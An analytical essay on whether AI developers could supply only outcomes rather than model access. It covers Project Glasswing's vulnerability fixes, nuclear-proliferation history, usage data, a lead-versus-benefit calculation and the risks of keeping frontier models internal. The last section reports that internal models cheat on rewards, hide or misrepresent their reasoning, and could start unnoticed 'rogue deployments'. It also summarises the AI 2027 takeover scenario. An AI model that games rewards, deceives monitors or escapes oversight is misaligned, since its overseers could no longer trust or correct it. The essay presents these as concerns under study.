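The partners, who included Anthropic's direct AI competitor Google, received Mythos as hosted software and could run it on their own code with their own instructions. The public received only the outcome. According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos. Anyone who installed that version got a safer browser without using Mythos or learning what the flaws were.

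Some organisations received more than the public but less than the partners. Quartz (2026) reported that large American banks shared what they found with community and regional banks. Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings confidential but dropped that condition in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

For open-source software, Anthropic did the searching itself, which is closer to a service. It scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The repaired flaws include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let attackers crash machines remotely. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. A third, in the cryptography library wolfSSL, would have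 let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank.

Fixing most of the flaws took longer than finding them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The security company VulnCheck was scathing about the later figures. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 37,966 findings in open-source software by 2 November, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 as fixed. KIberblick, a German technology site, points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that Anthropic's dashboard also counts fixes by maintainers who never answered its reports, which brings the total to 629. Maintainers had received reports of only 5,087 findings, so there was about one fix for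 every eight reports. That rate is still low, but much higher than Garrity's figures suggest. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and KIberblick runs a small flaw-finding project of its own, so neither is disinterested.

Partners repairing their own products may have done much more. Anthropic put their total at 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco employ people to fix the flaws they find, but outsiders cannot see how many of these they have fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic explained that publishing details too early would help attackers. This is true, but withholding them leaves the public unable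 to check most of the benefit.

A list of flaws makes people safer only after someone writes the fixes and users install them. Mythos sped up the search so much that human checking and repair became the slowest part of the work. To deliver the whole outcome, a developer would have to write, test and install the fixes itself, and its customers would have to give it much more control over their systems.

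Anthropic has since moved towards wider access. In October it let vetted security teams apply to use its models, including a newer Mythos, with weaker safeguards for the more trusted teams. A few months earlier, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* had argued that a limited release like Glasswing misses most of the benefits of a public one, while conceding that a public release would let rivals use the model for their own AI research or train their own models on its outputs.

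### What the Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima

When Anthropic announced Mythos, its competitors learned that a model could find flaws at this level. This would have been hard to avoid, because partners needed to know what they were being offered, and a sudden wave of repairs would have attracted attention anyway. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, though most of them were presumably working towards one already.

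A simple calculation shows when this kind of knowledge matters. Suppose a project would cost a rival *C* and bring in *V* if it succeeded. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that anyone could do it, and *q* the chance that this particular rival would succeed if so. The project is worth funding if

*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*

If *V* is $10 billion, *C* is $2 billion, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5, the expected return is $1 billion, which is less than *C*, so the rival should not invest. When someone else succeeds, *p* rises to 1, the expected return rises to $5 billion, and the project becomes attractive. A less skilled rival, with a *q* of 0.1, would expect only $1 billion even then. The demonstration does not change the expected return for a rival that was already convinced the project could work.

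The atomic bomb is the best-known case. When the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, it revealed that the bomb worked, even though the design was secret. Soviet physicists needed little convincing, because they had run a small programme since 1943 and spies had kept them informed about British and American work. The bombings had more effect on their government. Stalin responded by calling for a crash programme, according to the Nuclear Museum, and the physicists got money, labour and priority they had not had before.

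Six days after Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It described in general terms which methods of producing uranium and plutonium for bombs had worked, but left out most of the bomb's design. According to a historical account that the blogger voiks reposted in *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to protect the details and thought that people would soon learn the general picture from newspapers. Critics objected at the time that anyone who followed the general picture would find the details along the way. The Soviet Union quickly published a careful Russian translation, which was available to engineers who could not see the spies' reports.

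Spies supplied much of what the Smyth Report left out. In September 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the Soviets about production rates and improved designs. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* adds that a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb reached Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet project, in October. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one.

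How much credit spies deserve for the Soviet bomb is still a sensitive question. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence rather than Soviet physicists produced it. Yuli Khariton was the programme's lead scientist and had a reputation to defend. But his team still had to build the bomb, and in 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful design of its own.

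The Soviet Union got all this information within a few months, so nobody can say exactly how many years each part saved. An AI developer that supplied only outcomes would still demonstrate that its technology works, but it would not publish an account like the Smyth Report. The policy would not stop spies from stealing the design.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

Money, materials and a plan like the one in Fuchs's reports are not enough to build a nuclear bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing one also takes tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. They argue that if all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". The documents would survive, but a country that wanted the bomb again would have to rediscover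 much of the skill.

In an article for The Independent, the two sociologists gave the example of the physicist Eugene Wigner, who advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists expected trouble in producing the uranium and plutonium, not in turning them into a weapon. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

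Later programmes were not obviously faster, even with help. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union had the design but didn't test a bomb until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but it decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and didn't test one until October 1952. Tacit knowledge can't account for all of that time. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a country needs, including uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site, and a country could be slow to get any of them.

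In the calculation above, tacit knowledge affects *q*. A demonstration can persuade a rival to start, but gives it little of the skill needed to finish. This is more reassuring for a developer that sells cures or taxi rides than for one whose agents work on customers' computers. A human expert's skill is hard to copy partly because nobody records everything she does, whereas an agent's log records every command. The students that Kopiczko and colleagues trained picked up some of Luna's skill from commands alone.

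### What recipients have to disclose

The developer also learns about its customers when it performs a service directly. A pill's manufacturer learns almost nothing about someone who buys it at a pharmacy, but a taxi company knows where each passenger got in and out, and after a year it could probably work out where she lives and worships and which clinic she visits. A doctor needs a patient's history, and a robot that cleans a house sees the inside of it. An agent that manages a company's accounts needs passwords and may read documents unrelated to the job.

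Using the leading models means sending data to someone else's servers, which Lù and Reddy mention as one reason to want small models that people can run themselves. Glasswing partners faced a more serious version of this problem. To get help, they had to let Mythos examine their code, which produced a list of unrepaired flaws in software that millions of people use, and an attacker would want that list more than the code.

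Even requesting a service can reveal information, because the requester has to say what is wrong. A government that asks for help with an unusual infection discloses an outbreak, and an army that asks for radar repairs discloses that its radar is broken.

Performing services directly can increase the developer's lead. The developer learns which problems people most want solved and where its AI fails, and if its contracts allow, it can train its next model on the work. Rivals that receive only the outcomes get no comparable data. A service that reveals almost nothing to rivals may therefore leave them further behind than offering no service would.

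Customers could protect their data by running the AI on their own computers, but then they would have a copy of the model, which the developer most wants to keep to itself. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that neither side can read, which might protect both the data and the model if both sides trust the chip's maker. Without such protection, one side has to expose what it would rather hide. A hospital may agree to share its data under strict privacy laws. A defence ministry probably won't send its weapons designs to a foreign company, however good the company's AI is at fixing them, especially if the company could later cut off the service.

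## How much of the benefit outcomes alone could carry

A developer that supplied only goods and services could keep much more of its lead than one that answers anyone's questions, but it would have to stop offering most of what people use AI for today.

### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model classified one message from each by what the user wanted. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, such as an explanation of how correlation differs from causation. "Doing" messages tell ChatGPT to produce something, such as a rewritten email or a computer program. "Expressing" messages do neither and mostly share a feeling or an opinion.

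| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, whole period | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| All, late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |
| Work-related only | 35% | 56% | 9% |

The sample leaves out business accounts, so it probably understates work and therefore doing.

Outcomes-only delivery would also end most Doing messages, even though these look most like requests for outcomes because the user wants a finished thing. The user makes the request to the model directly and often supplies the material. About two-thirds of the writing requests to ChatGPT were to edit, translate or otherwise change the user's own text, which a developer can't do in advance. The developer could take in documents and send back edited ones, but that would effectively be a chatbot, and rivals could train on the results.

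Later figures in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) show that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. Outside work, "asking" is still the largest category. In OpenAI's data on a million consumer messages a month, practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Those figures omit Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. So a growing number of people hand over whole tasks, while ordinary ChatGPT users still mostly ask for information or advice.

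In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified the main output of conversations in its chat and office-work products, excluding its coding tool. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Explanations, guidance and similar replies made up about a third of conversations. Documents, presentations and other written work made up another third, and code and technical work about a sixth. In personal conversations, explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%) were the most common outputs, whereas at work documents were the most common at 20% and explanations made up only 9%.

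### Why use is a poor measure of value

A count of messages gives every message the same weight. Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifier "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a question unrelated to work, and it would count as much as a question about whether chest pain needs an ambulance. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by 65,689 American adults, health is the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. Some of those conversations may have saved lives, but their share of the total doesn't show whether any did.

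The amount of computing used is a better guide in some ways. Anthropic found that conversations matching the tasks of better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens. A typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation, and building an app uses more than three times as many. But a short explanation can still be valuable, and a two-line warning about mixing medicines may be worth more than an app. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, although conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

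Economists can also ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate of this kind by Collis and Brynjolfsson, which puts the benefit of generative AI to American consumers at $97 billion or more in 2024. The estimate measures value rather than use, but it covers generative AI as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much of the value came from answers.

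People also use a tool for what it does well, which may not be what they most need. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

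The worst flaw in these figures, for judging outcomes-only delivery, is that physical goods have a share of zero because the companies don't offer them. One cure for a common cancer could be worth more than a year of everybody's chatbot conversations, and it would help people who have never used AI. The usage studies therefore can't show that goods would provide only a small part of the benefit. They do show that under outcomes-only delivery, hundreds of millions of people would lose something they now choose to use every week.

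### Benefits that consist in understanding

Pills and robots could not make up for some of that loss. Education is the clearest example, and Chatterji and colleagues classed 10.2% of all messages as requests for tutoring or teaching. But if a developer closes only its best model, students lose only the difference between that model and the next best tutor. That difference is probably small for school algebra, which weaker public models can already teach. It would be much larger for a doctoral student in a field where the leading AI has made discoveries that are not in the textbooks and that only it can explain.

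People want results from science, as they do from medicine, but they also want to understand how the world works, as they do from education. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the AI what to investigate. Those working on a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked the AI to refine or criticize it. After about a third of requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the response. A finished discovery can't replace this kind of exchange, because the exchange depends on the scientist's own idea.

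Closing the model would also prevent some good outcomes. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells one of the tools, led the study. Part of the saved time goes into problems the leading developer would never have picked. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for checking AI's output. If ideas are piling up faster than anyone can test them, a developer might help science more by running experiments for other people's laboratories, as a service, than by supplying more ideas.

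Advice helps people make choices that depend on what they care about. Suppose the leading developer's robots can remove a throat tumour in two ways, and the more reliable operation is more likely to damage the voice. A singer and a retired accountant might reasonably choose differently. The developer can perform either operation, but the patient has to understand both to choose the right one. Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's economic value comes largely from supporting decisions like these, and they found that users were more satisfied with replies when they asked for information or advice than when they asked ChatGPT to do a task.

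Public deliberation requires many people to understand the same thing at once. A developer could build a town's flood wall overnight, but someone has to decide which streets it protects and who pays. If the AI only delivers the wall it prefers, the residents miss the chance to debate those choices and learn each other's reasons. To have that debate, they need to know what each design would cost and whom it would leave exposed, explained clearly enough that they can dispute it.

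Some of these benefits don't require a conversation. The developer could publish an account of the two operations or the possible walls once, for everyone, without losing much of its lead. Tutoring, personal advice and criticism of a half-formed idea need an exchange with the person. If that exchange is open to everyone, a rival can use scripts to copy the model, and the defences against copying are weak. Outcomes-only delivery therefore gives up the most where people need to talk with the leading model about their own case. A weaker public model can cover part of that, but nobody has measured how much.

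### Hayek's objection

Even if a benefit could take the form of a finished product, someone would still have to decide which products to make. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't make such decisions well, because nobody can gather the knowledge they require. He accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", and each person has only a little of it. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty space on tramp steamers. Hayek thought a planner could not get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians lump together items that differ in ways that matter to the person on the spot.

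The developer might ship a new drug to a district where official figures list tuberculosis as the main cause of death. The nurse at the clinic knows that the road floods for three months a year, that the refrigerator has power for four hours a day, and that patients stop taking any pill that turns their urine red because they think it is blood. If she could question the AI, or if a local pharmacist had its design program, they could look for a version that withstands heat and doesn't colour urine. If she receives only the finished drug, she has to rely on the developer to ask her what she knows.

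Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users gives this some support. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Respondents most often mentioned judgment and knowledge of the situation when asked which tasks AI would never be able to do. Experienced workers have an obvious reason to believe that AI can do less of their work, and the respondents were regular users of one product. But the results fit Hayek's account of knowledge that people gain on the job and outsiders lack.

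A very capable AI could interview the nurse and ten thousand others on the same afternoon, each in her own language, read the clinics' stock records and change the shipments every week. It could also use sensors or delivery robots to see which roads flood. Hayek's planner worked with averages because no office could handle every particular case, but an AI might not need them. The interviews would also reveal very little to rivals, because the AI would be asking questions rather than sharing what it knows.

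This answers a good part of the objection, but some of the knowledge is hard to collect by asking. People often discover what they want only when they have a choice in front of them. They may also distort their answers when those answers determine what they get. A clinic director who expects the developer to halve every request will ask for double. For the AI to know each district better, the people there also have to disclose more to a foreign company.

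Hayek's own solution was prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine closed or a factory found a new use. A developer that sold its goods would get similar signals, so Hayek's argument counts less against a seller than against a planner who hands things out. But sales show only which of the goods on offer people want, and they reveal little about what people with no money want. When only one company can make a cure, the price also reflects that company's decisions as well as scarcity. Letting users apply the AI to their own circumstances avoids most of these problems, but outcomes-only delivery rules that out.

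### An illustrative calculation

A small model with invented numbers helps show how benefit and leakage are related. Suppose the leading developer has a 24-month lead and wants to keep at least 18 months of it, perhaps because it expects to need that long to make its next AI safe. It can then lose up to six months. Suppose also that the whole benefit of its AI is 100 points.

| Delivery form | Benefit (points) | Lead lost (months) | Points per month lost |
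|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and explanations, for anyone who asks | 35 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Software, without a copy of the AI itself | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Physical goods, except chips and general-purpose machines | 25 | 3 | 8.3 |
| Services | 15 | 1 | 15 |

Write *b* for a form's benefit and *l* for the months of lead it costs. The developer can offer any combination for which

24 − Σ*l* ≥ 18

and it should choose the one with the largest Σ*b*. Answers are out, since they would cut the lead to 14 months even if the developer offered nothing else. Software alone leaves exactly 18 months and carries 25 points, with no room for anything more. Goods and services together cost four months, leave a lead of 20 and carry 40 points. That is the best the developer can do with whole forms, so in this example the rule recommends outcomes-only delivery.

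It also delivers less than half of the benefit. If goods were worth 50 points and answers only 10, the developer would offer the same two forms, but they would deliver 65 points. Which forms the developer can offer depends on how much they leak, which engineers could in principle estimate. Whether those forms deliver most of the benefit depends on how people value a cure relative to a conversation, and they will disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

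Dividing the forms more finely makes a large difference. Suppose that 15 of the 35 points for answers come from explanations that the developer could publish, and that publishing them shortens its lead by one month. Goods, services and published explanations then account for 55 points and leave a lead of 19 months. A developer that refused on principle to explain anything would give up those 15 points to keep a month of lead it could spare.

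The sums treat the forms as independent, but they aren't. A drug is worth more when doctors understand it, so goods and explanations together may be worth more than the total of their points. Leakage also overlaps, since a rival that has already trained on a million answers will probably learn less from a program.

### If rivals would learn it anyway

Suppose rivals would get half of this help even if the developer released nothing, from their own research or from other companies' models, and that the 24-month lead already reflects this. Each form then shortens the lead by half as much: answers by five months, software by three, goods by one and a half, and services by half a month. Software, goods and services together now shorten it by five months and provide 65 points of the benefit. If rivals would get 70% of the help anyway, all four forms together shorten the lead by 30% of 20 months,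 which is exactly six months, so the developer can offer all four.

The answer changes if the developer's estimate of a 24-month lead assumed that rivals had no other source of help. All four forms together would have given rivals 20 months of help. If they get half of that elsewhere, the lead shrinks by ten months even if the developer releases nothing, leaving 14. That is already below the minimum, so the rule forbids every form, although goods and services together would now shorten the lead by only two months. A developer that followed the rule would withhold a cure to protect a minimum lead it no longer had. It makes more sense in this case to drop the fixed minimum and weigh the months that withholding would save against the benefit given up.

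Nobody knows the fraction, but for AI it is unlikely to be near zero. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants the United States to punish Chinese companies that distil American models through fraud, but he still expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He attributes the efficiency of R1 mainly to a change in how DeepSeek did reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward), and he describes Moonshot's work on swarms of agents as the company's own. Anthropic likewise needed no help from OpenAI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

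The fraction also differs between discoveries. When several companies are pursuing the same idea, withholding it for six months may give the leader only a few weeks' advantage. Developers have the most reason to withhold ideas nobody else was looking for, since those could stay exclusive for years.

### What it would cost the developer

A company that closed its model to customers would lose the subscriptions and usage fees that help pay for the next one. A drug company waits years for clinical trials before its first sale. Isomorphic has billions from investors to cover that wait, but a company that trains the largest models needs far more money, and sooner. If lost income meant fewer computers, the policy could shorten the lead it was meant to protect.

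Some of the lost customers would be rivals. The newsletter writer Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, mentions reports that Meta, which builds its own models, spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. A developer that turned Meta away would lose that revenue but would also stop supplying a competitor with a capable research assistant. If a public model is good enough to do AI research, a competitor can use it to build the next model without having paid to develop the earlier ones. A rival would therefore have to pay a very high price to make up for the developer's lost lead.

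Most other customers would go elsewhere. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese open models now handle the majority of the world's AI work and compete with American ones on price. Someone who loses access to the best model will probably use one a few months behind. The public then loses less than the usage studies suggest, since people still get answers that are only slightly worse. But the developer alone bears the cost of closing its model, while its competitors collect the income and learn what customers want. A single company is therefore unlikely to close its model to protect its lead unless it expects to earn more from goods and services, or unless its nearest competitors agree to do the same.

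The supply of goods and services is also slow to expand. By July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, according to Chatterji and colleagues. By contrast, even if the developer opened 100,000 clinics that each treated 20 patients a day, they would need 500 days to treat a billion people once. Outside manufacturers and hospitals could do much of the work, but only if the developer taught them its methods, which could then reach rivals.

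People also have to supervise the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A company in that position would struggle to oversee agents that also ran clinics and factories for the rest of the world.

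A developer that keeps a model private gains a large advantage from using it. In a September 2026 post quoted by Liberty, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, called GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it raised productivity so much that the company moved some plans forward by six months. OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Liberty points out that this doesn't make research 3.1 times faster, and Sottiaux has an interest in praising his company's product. Still, if a private model saves its developer even two or three months, every release has to earn enough to make up for ending that advantage.

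This incentive gives a developer a reason to withhold its model but no reason to supply cures, which the policy also requires. The chips needed to design a drug for a rare disease could also run experiments for the next model, and a company in a race will usually prefer the experiments. Left to commercial motives, a developer might well withhold its model, use it mainly for its own work, and sell a few outcomes with high margins. That would deliver much less of the benefit than the 40 points in the calculation, and it would bring the dangers of a powerful model that few outsiders ever see.

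### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

Withholding knowledge could also backfire by giving others a reason to build their own systems. Satellite navigation is a useful test because the United States has for decades supplied it in nearly outcomes-only form. Anyone with a receiver can use the US military's Global Positioning System (GPS) to find their position for free, while the satellites and the most secure signals stay under American control. Until May 2000, the military also deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so positions could be off by up to about 100 metres.

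Europe and China both built their own satellite navigation systems. China approved its system, BeiDou, in 1994, offered a regional service from 2012 and completed the global network in 2020. European governments approved Galileo in 2002, over American objections, and it began its first services in 2016. Supporters of Galileo said that Europe should not depend on a signal that a foreign military could degrade or switch off, and they also wanted the contracts and jobs.

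The dates make it hard to argue that Europe and China decided to build their own satellite navigation systems because they were excluded from the benefits of GPS. Europe committed to Galileo almost two years after the United States had stopped blurring the civilian signal. GPS was then better than ever and still free, but Europe did not control it. A retired Chinese officer later said that in 1996, during a crisis over Taiwan, China lost track of two missiles it had fired and suspected that the United States had interfered with GPS. The story may explain some of China's determination, but China had already approved BeiDou in 1994.

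European policy towards China was closer to exclusion. In 2003 China agreed to join Galileo and pledged €200 million. The Europeans kept China out of the most sensitive parts of the system, and China turned to expanding BeiDou from a regional network into a global one. It might have done so anyway, since a country that wants to guide missiles by satellite is unlikely to rely on a European signal.

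Even with strong motives, Galileo and BeiDou took a long time to build. GPS was fully operational in 1995, so the United States had a global civilian service about 21 years before Galileo's first services and 25 years before BeiDou's network was complete. Resentment can get a programme funded, but the programme still has to obtain atomic clocks and launch satellites. The extra systems did bring the public some benefit, because many phones now combine signals from several systems to get better positions among tall buildings.

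The companies and governments nearest the front in AI are already spending heavily to catch up, and being refused access would give them little extra reason to do so. Countries that now rent American models and have no serious programme of their own are more likely to react as Europe did. In the earlier calculation, withholding answers preserved ten months of the developer's lead. If the refusal led a rival's government to double its funding, and the money helped the rival catch up eight months sooner, the developer would have given up 35 points of benefit and the good will of its former customers for only two extra months of lead.

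## The risk of keeping the strongest model inside one company

Outcomes-only delivery limits what outsiders receive, but not what the developer does with its own model. The developer could use the model to build a stronger one, with almost nobody outside the company watching. Some critics think this is more dangerous than letting the public use the model.

### The debate at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People inside and outside the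 companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether.

The sources gave two technical reasons for concern. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Companies have also relied on reading models' written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Both problems affect internal models as much as public ones.

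One suggestion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and serve outsiders through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. This would be outcomes-only delivery if customers received a finished proof or a drug. If they could ask the model their own questions through the product, it would be hosted software with a narrower purpose, and rivals could train on its answers.

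OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly for internal use. Opinion was more divided among the 20 who gave a clear view on models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release,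 and six thought it would depend on the company or gave other mixed answers. The sample may lean towards people who worry about the subject, because 182 researchers received invitations and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations and professional contacts.

Participants gave mostly commercial reasons for expecting secrecy. They cited protecting a competitive advantage in 12 interviews, the shortage of computing power in ten, and the danger of the technology spreading in six. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling that computing to customers look wasteful. As reasons against expecting secrecy, participants cited the need for revenue and investment in ten interviews and possible government intervention in seven. One predicted that the FBI would raid a company that tried to keep such a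 model to itself.

### Using a model to build the next one

A private model can help build its successor by writing code, running experiments and preparing training data. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

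Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

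Kwa (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the amount of code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa calculates, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation.

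These estimates cover everything AI does for Anthropic's researchers, including work by models that customers can also use, so they don't show how much of the speed-up depends on keeping the best model private. They do show that a company could gain a great deal from a model it never sells.

### Mistakes that pass to the successor

AI Futures Notes explains why internal use might be the more dangerous stage. A company first uses a model internally to develop a better one, then releases that one. If the released model can seize power and has that goal, the catastrophe happens after release. But the internal model had already shaped its successor's goals, so a safety test at release may come too late. A successor that capable might behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape.

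The fictional scenario *AI 2027* illustrates the problem. In late 2027 a model called Agent-4 takes over all of a company's AI research and builds Agent-5, whose goals nobody intended. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Agent-5 first kills people in 2030, long after they have lost the chance to stop it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the usual pre-release tests of AI models to crash tests for cars. Crash tests make sense because a car mainly endangers the people who buy and use it, but an AI model can cause harm before anyone buys it if employees are already using it. According to Mills, unreleased models have caused some of the industry's most alarming safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

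Some evidence supports other parts of the argument. In the owl experiment described earlier, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass a preference to another model through training data that has no visible connection to that preference, if both models start from the same base. A company that uses one version of its model to write training data for the next could easily meet that condition. But a liking for owls is very different from a desire for power, and the experiment doesn't show that a dangerous goal would survive the rest of a company's training and testing.

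METR has also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Companies may watch these agents less closely than expected. Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that companies had often not applied safeguards to models used internally (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

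Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that if a company doesn't trust a model with the public, it shouldn't trust that model to build the next one either. In his view, the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. For example, if its monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, the company can't rely on them to catch agents sabotaging the next model's training data.

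This argument is more convincing about monitoring than about misuse. A model might be unsafe for the public only because a determined user could trick it into designing a virus. Employees are much less likely to try, and the same model might do its research honestly. Patel's conclusion follows when a company withholds a model because it can't control it, as Axios's sources described, but not when the company trusts the model but worries that some members of the public would misuse it.

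### The gap between private and public models

METR's report charts the scores of Anthropic's internal and public models on the company's capability index over time. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to calculate the daily gap from late February to late September 2026. On average, the best model available to most employees was about 5 points ahead of the best public one. The average was 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic rolled back the release of Claude Fable, and 4.5 under another assumption.

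The index's rate of growth shows how much time a gap in points represents. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts that rate at 15.5 points a year at first, and 28.8 points a year after progress sped up. A gap of 5 points is nearly four months of progress at the slower rate and about two months at the faster one.

The true gap may have been wider, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a small team may have had it earlier. But the period Brinton covers includes the months when Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public, which may have made the gap wider than usual. Employees had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, over a month before the public announcement.

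A delay of the same length also matters more when research speeds up. If a company releases its models *g* months late and improves them at *r* times the old pace, the public is behind by

*g* × *r* months of progress at the old pace

With a delay of three months, the gap grows from 3 months of old-pace progress to 5.7 when *r* rises from 1 to 1.9.

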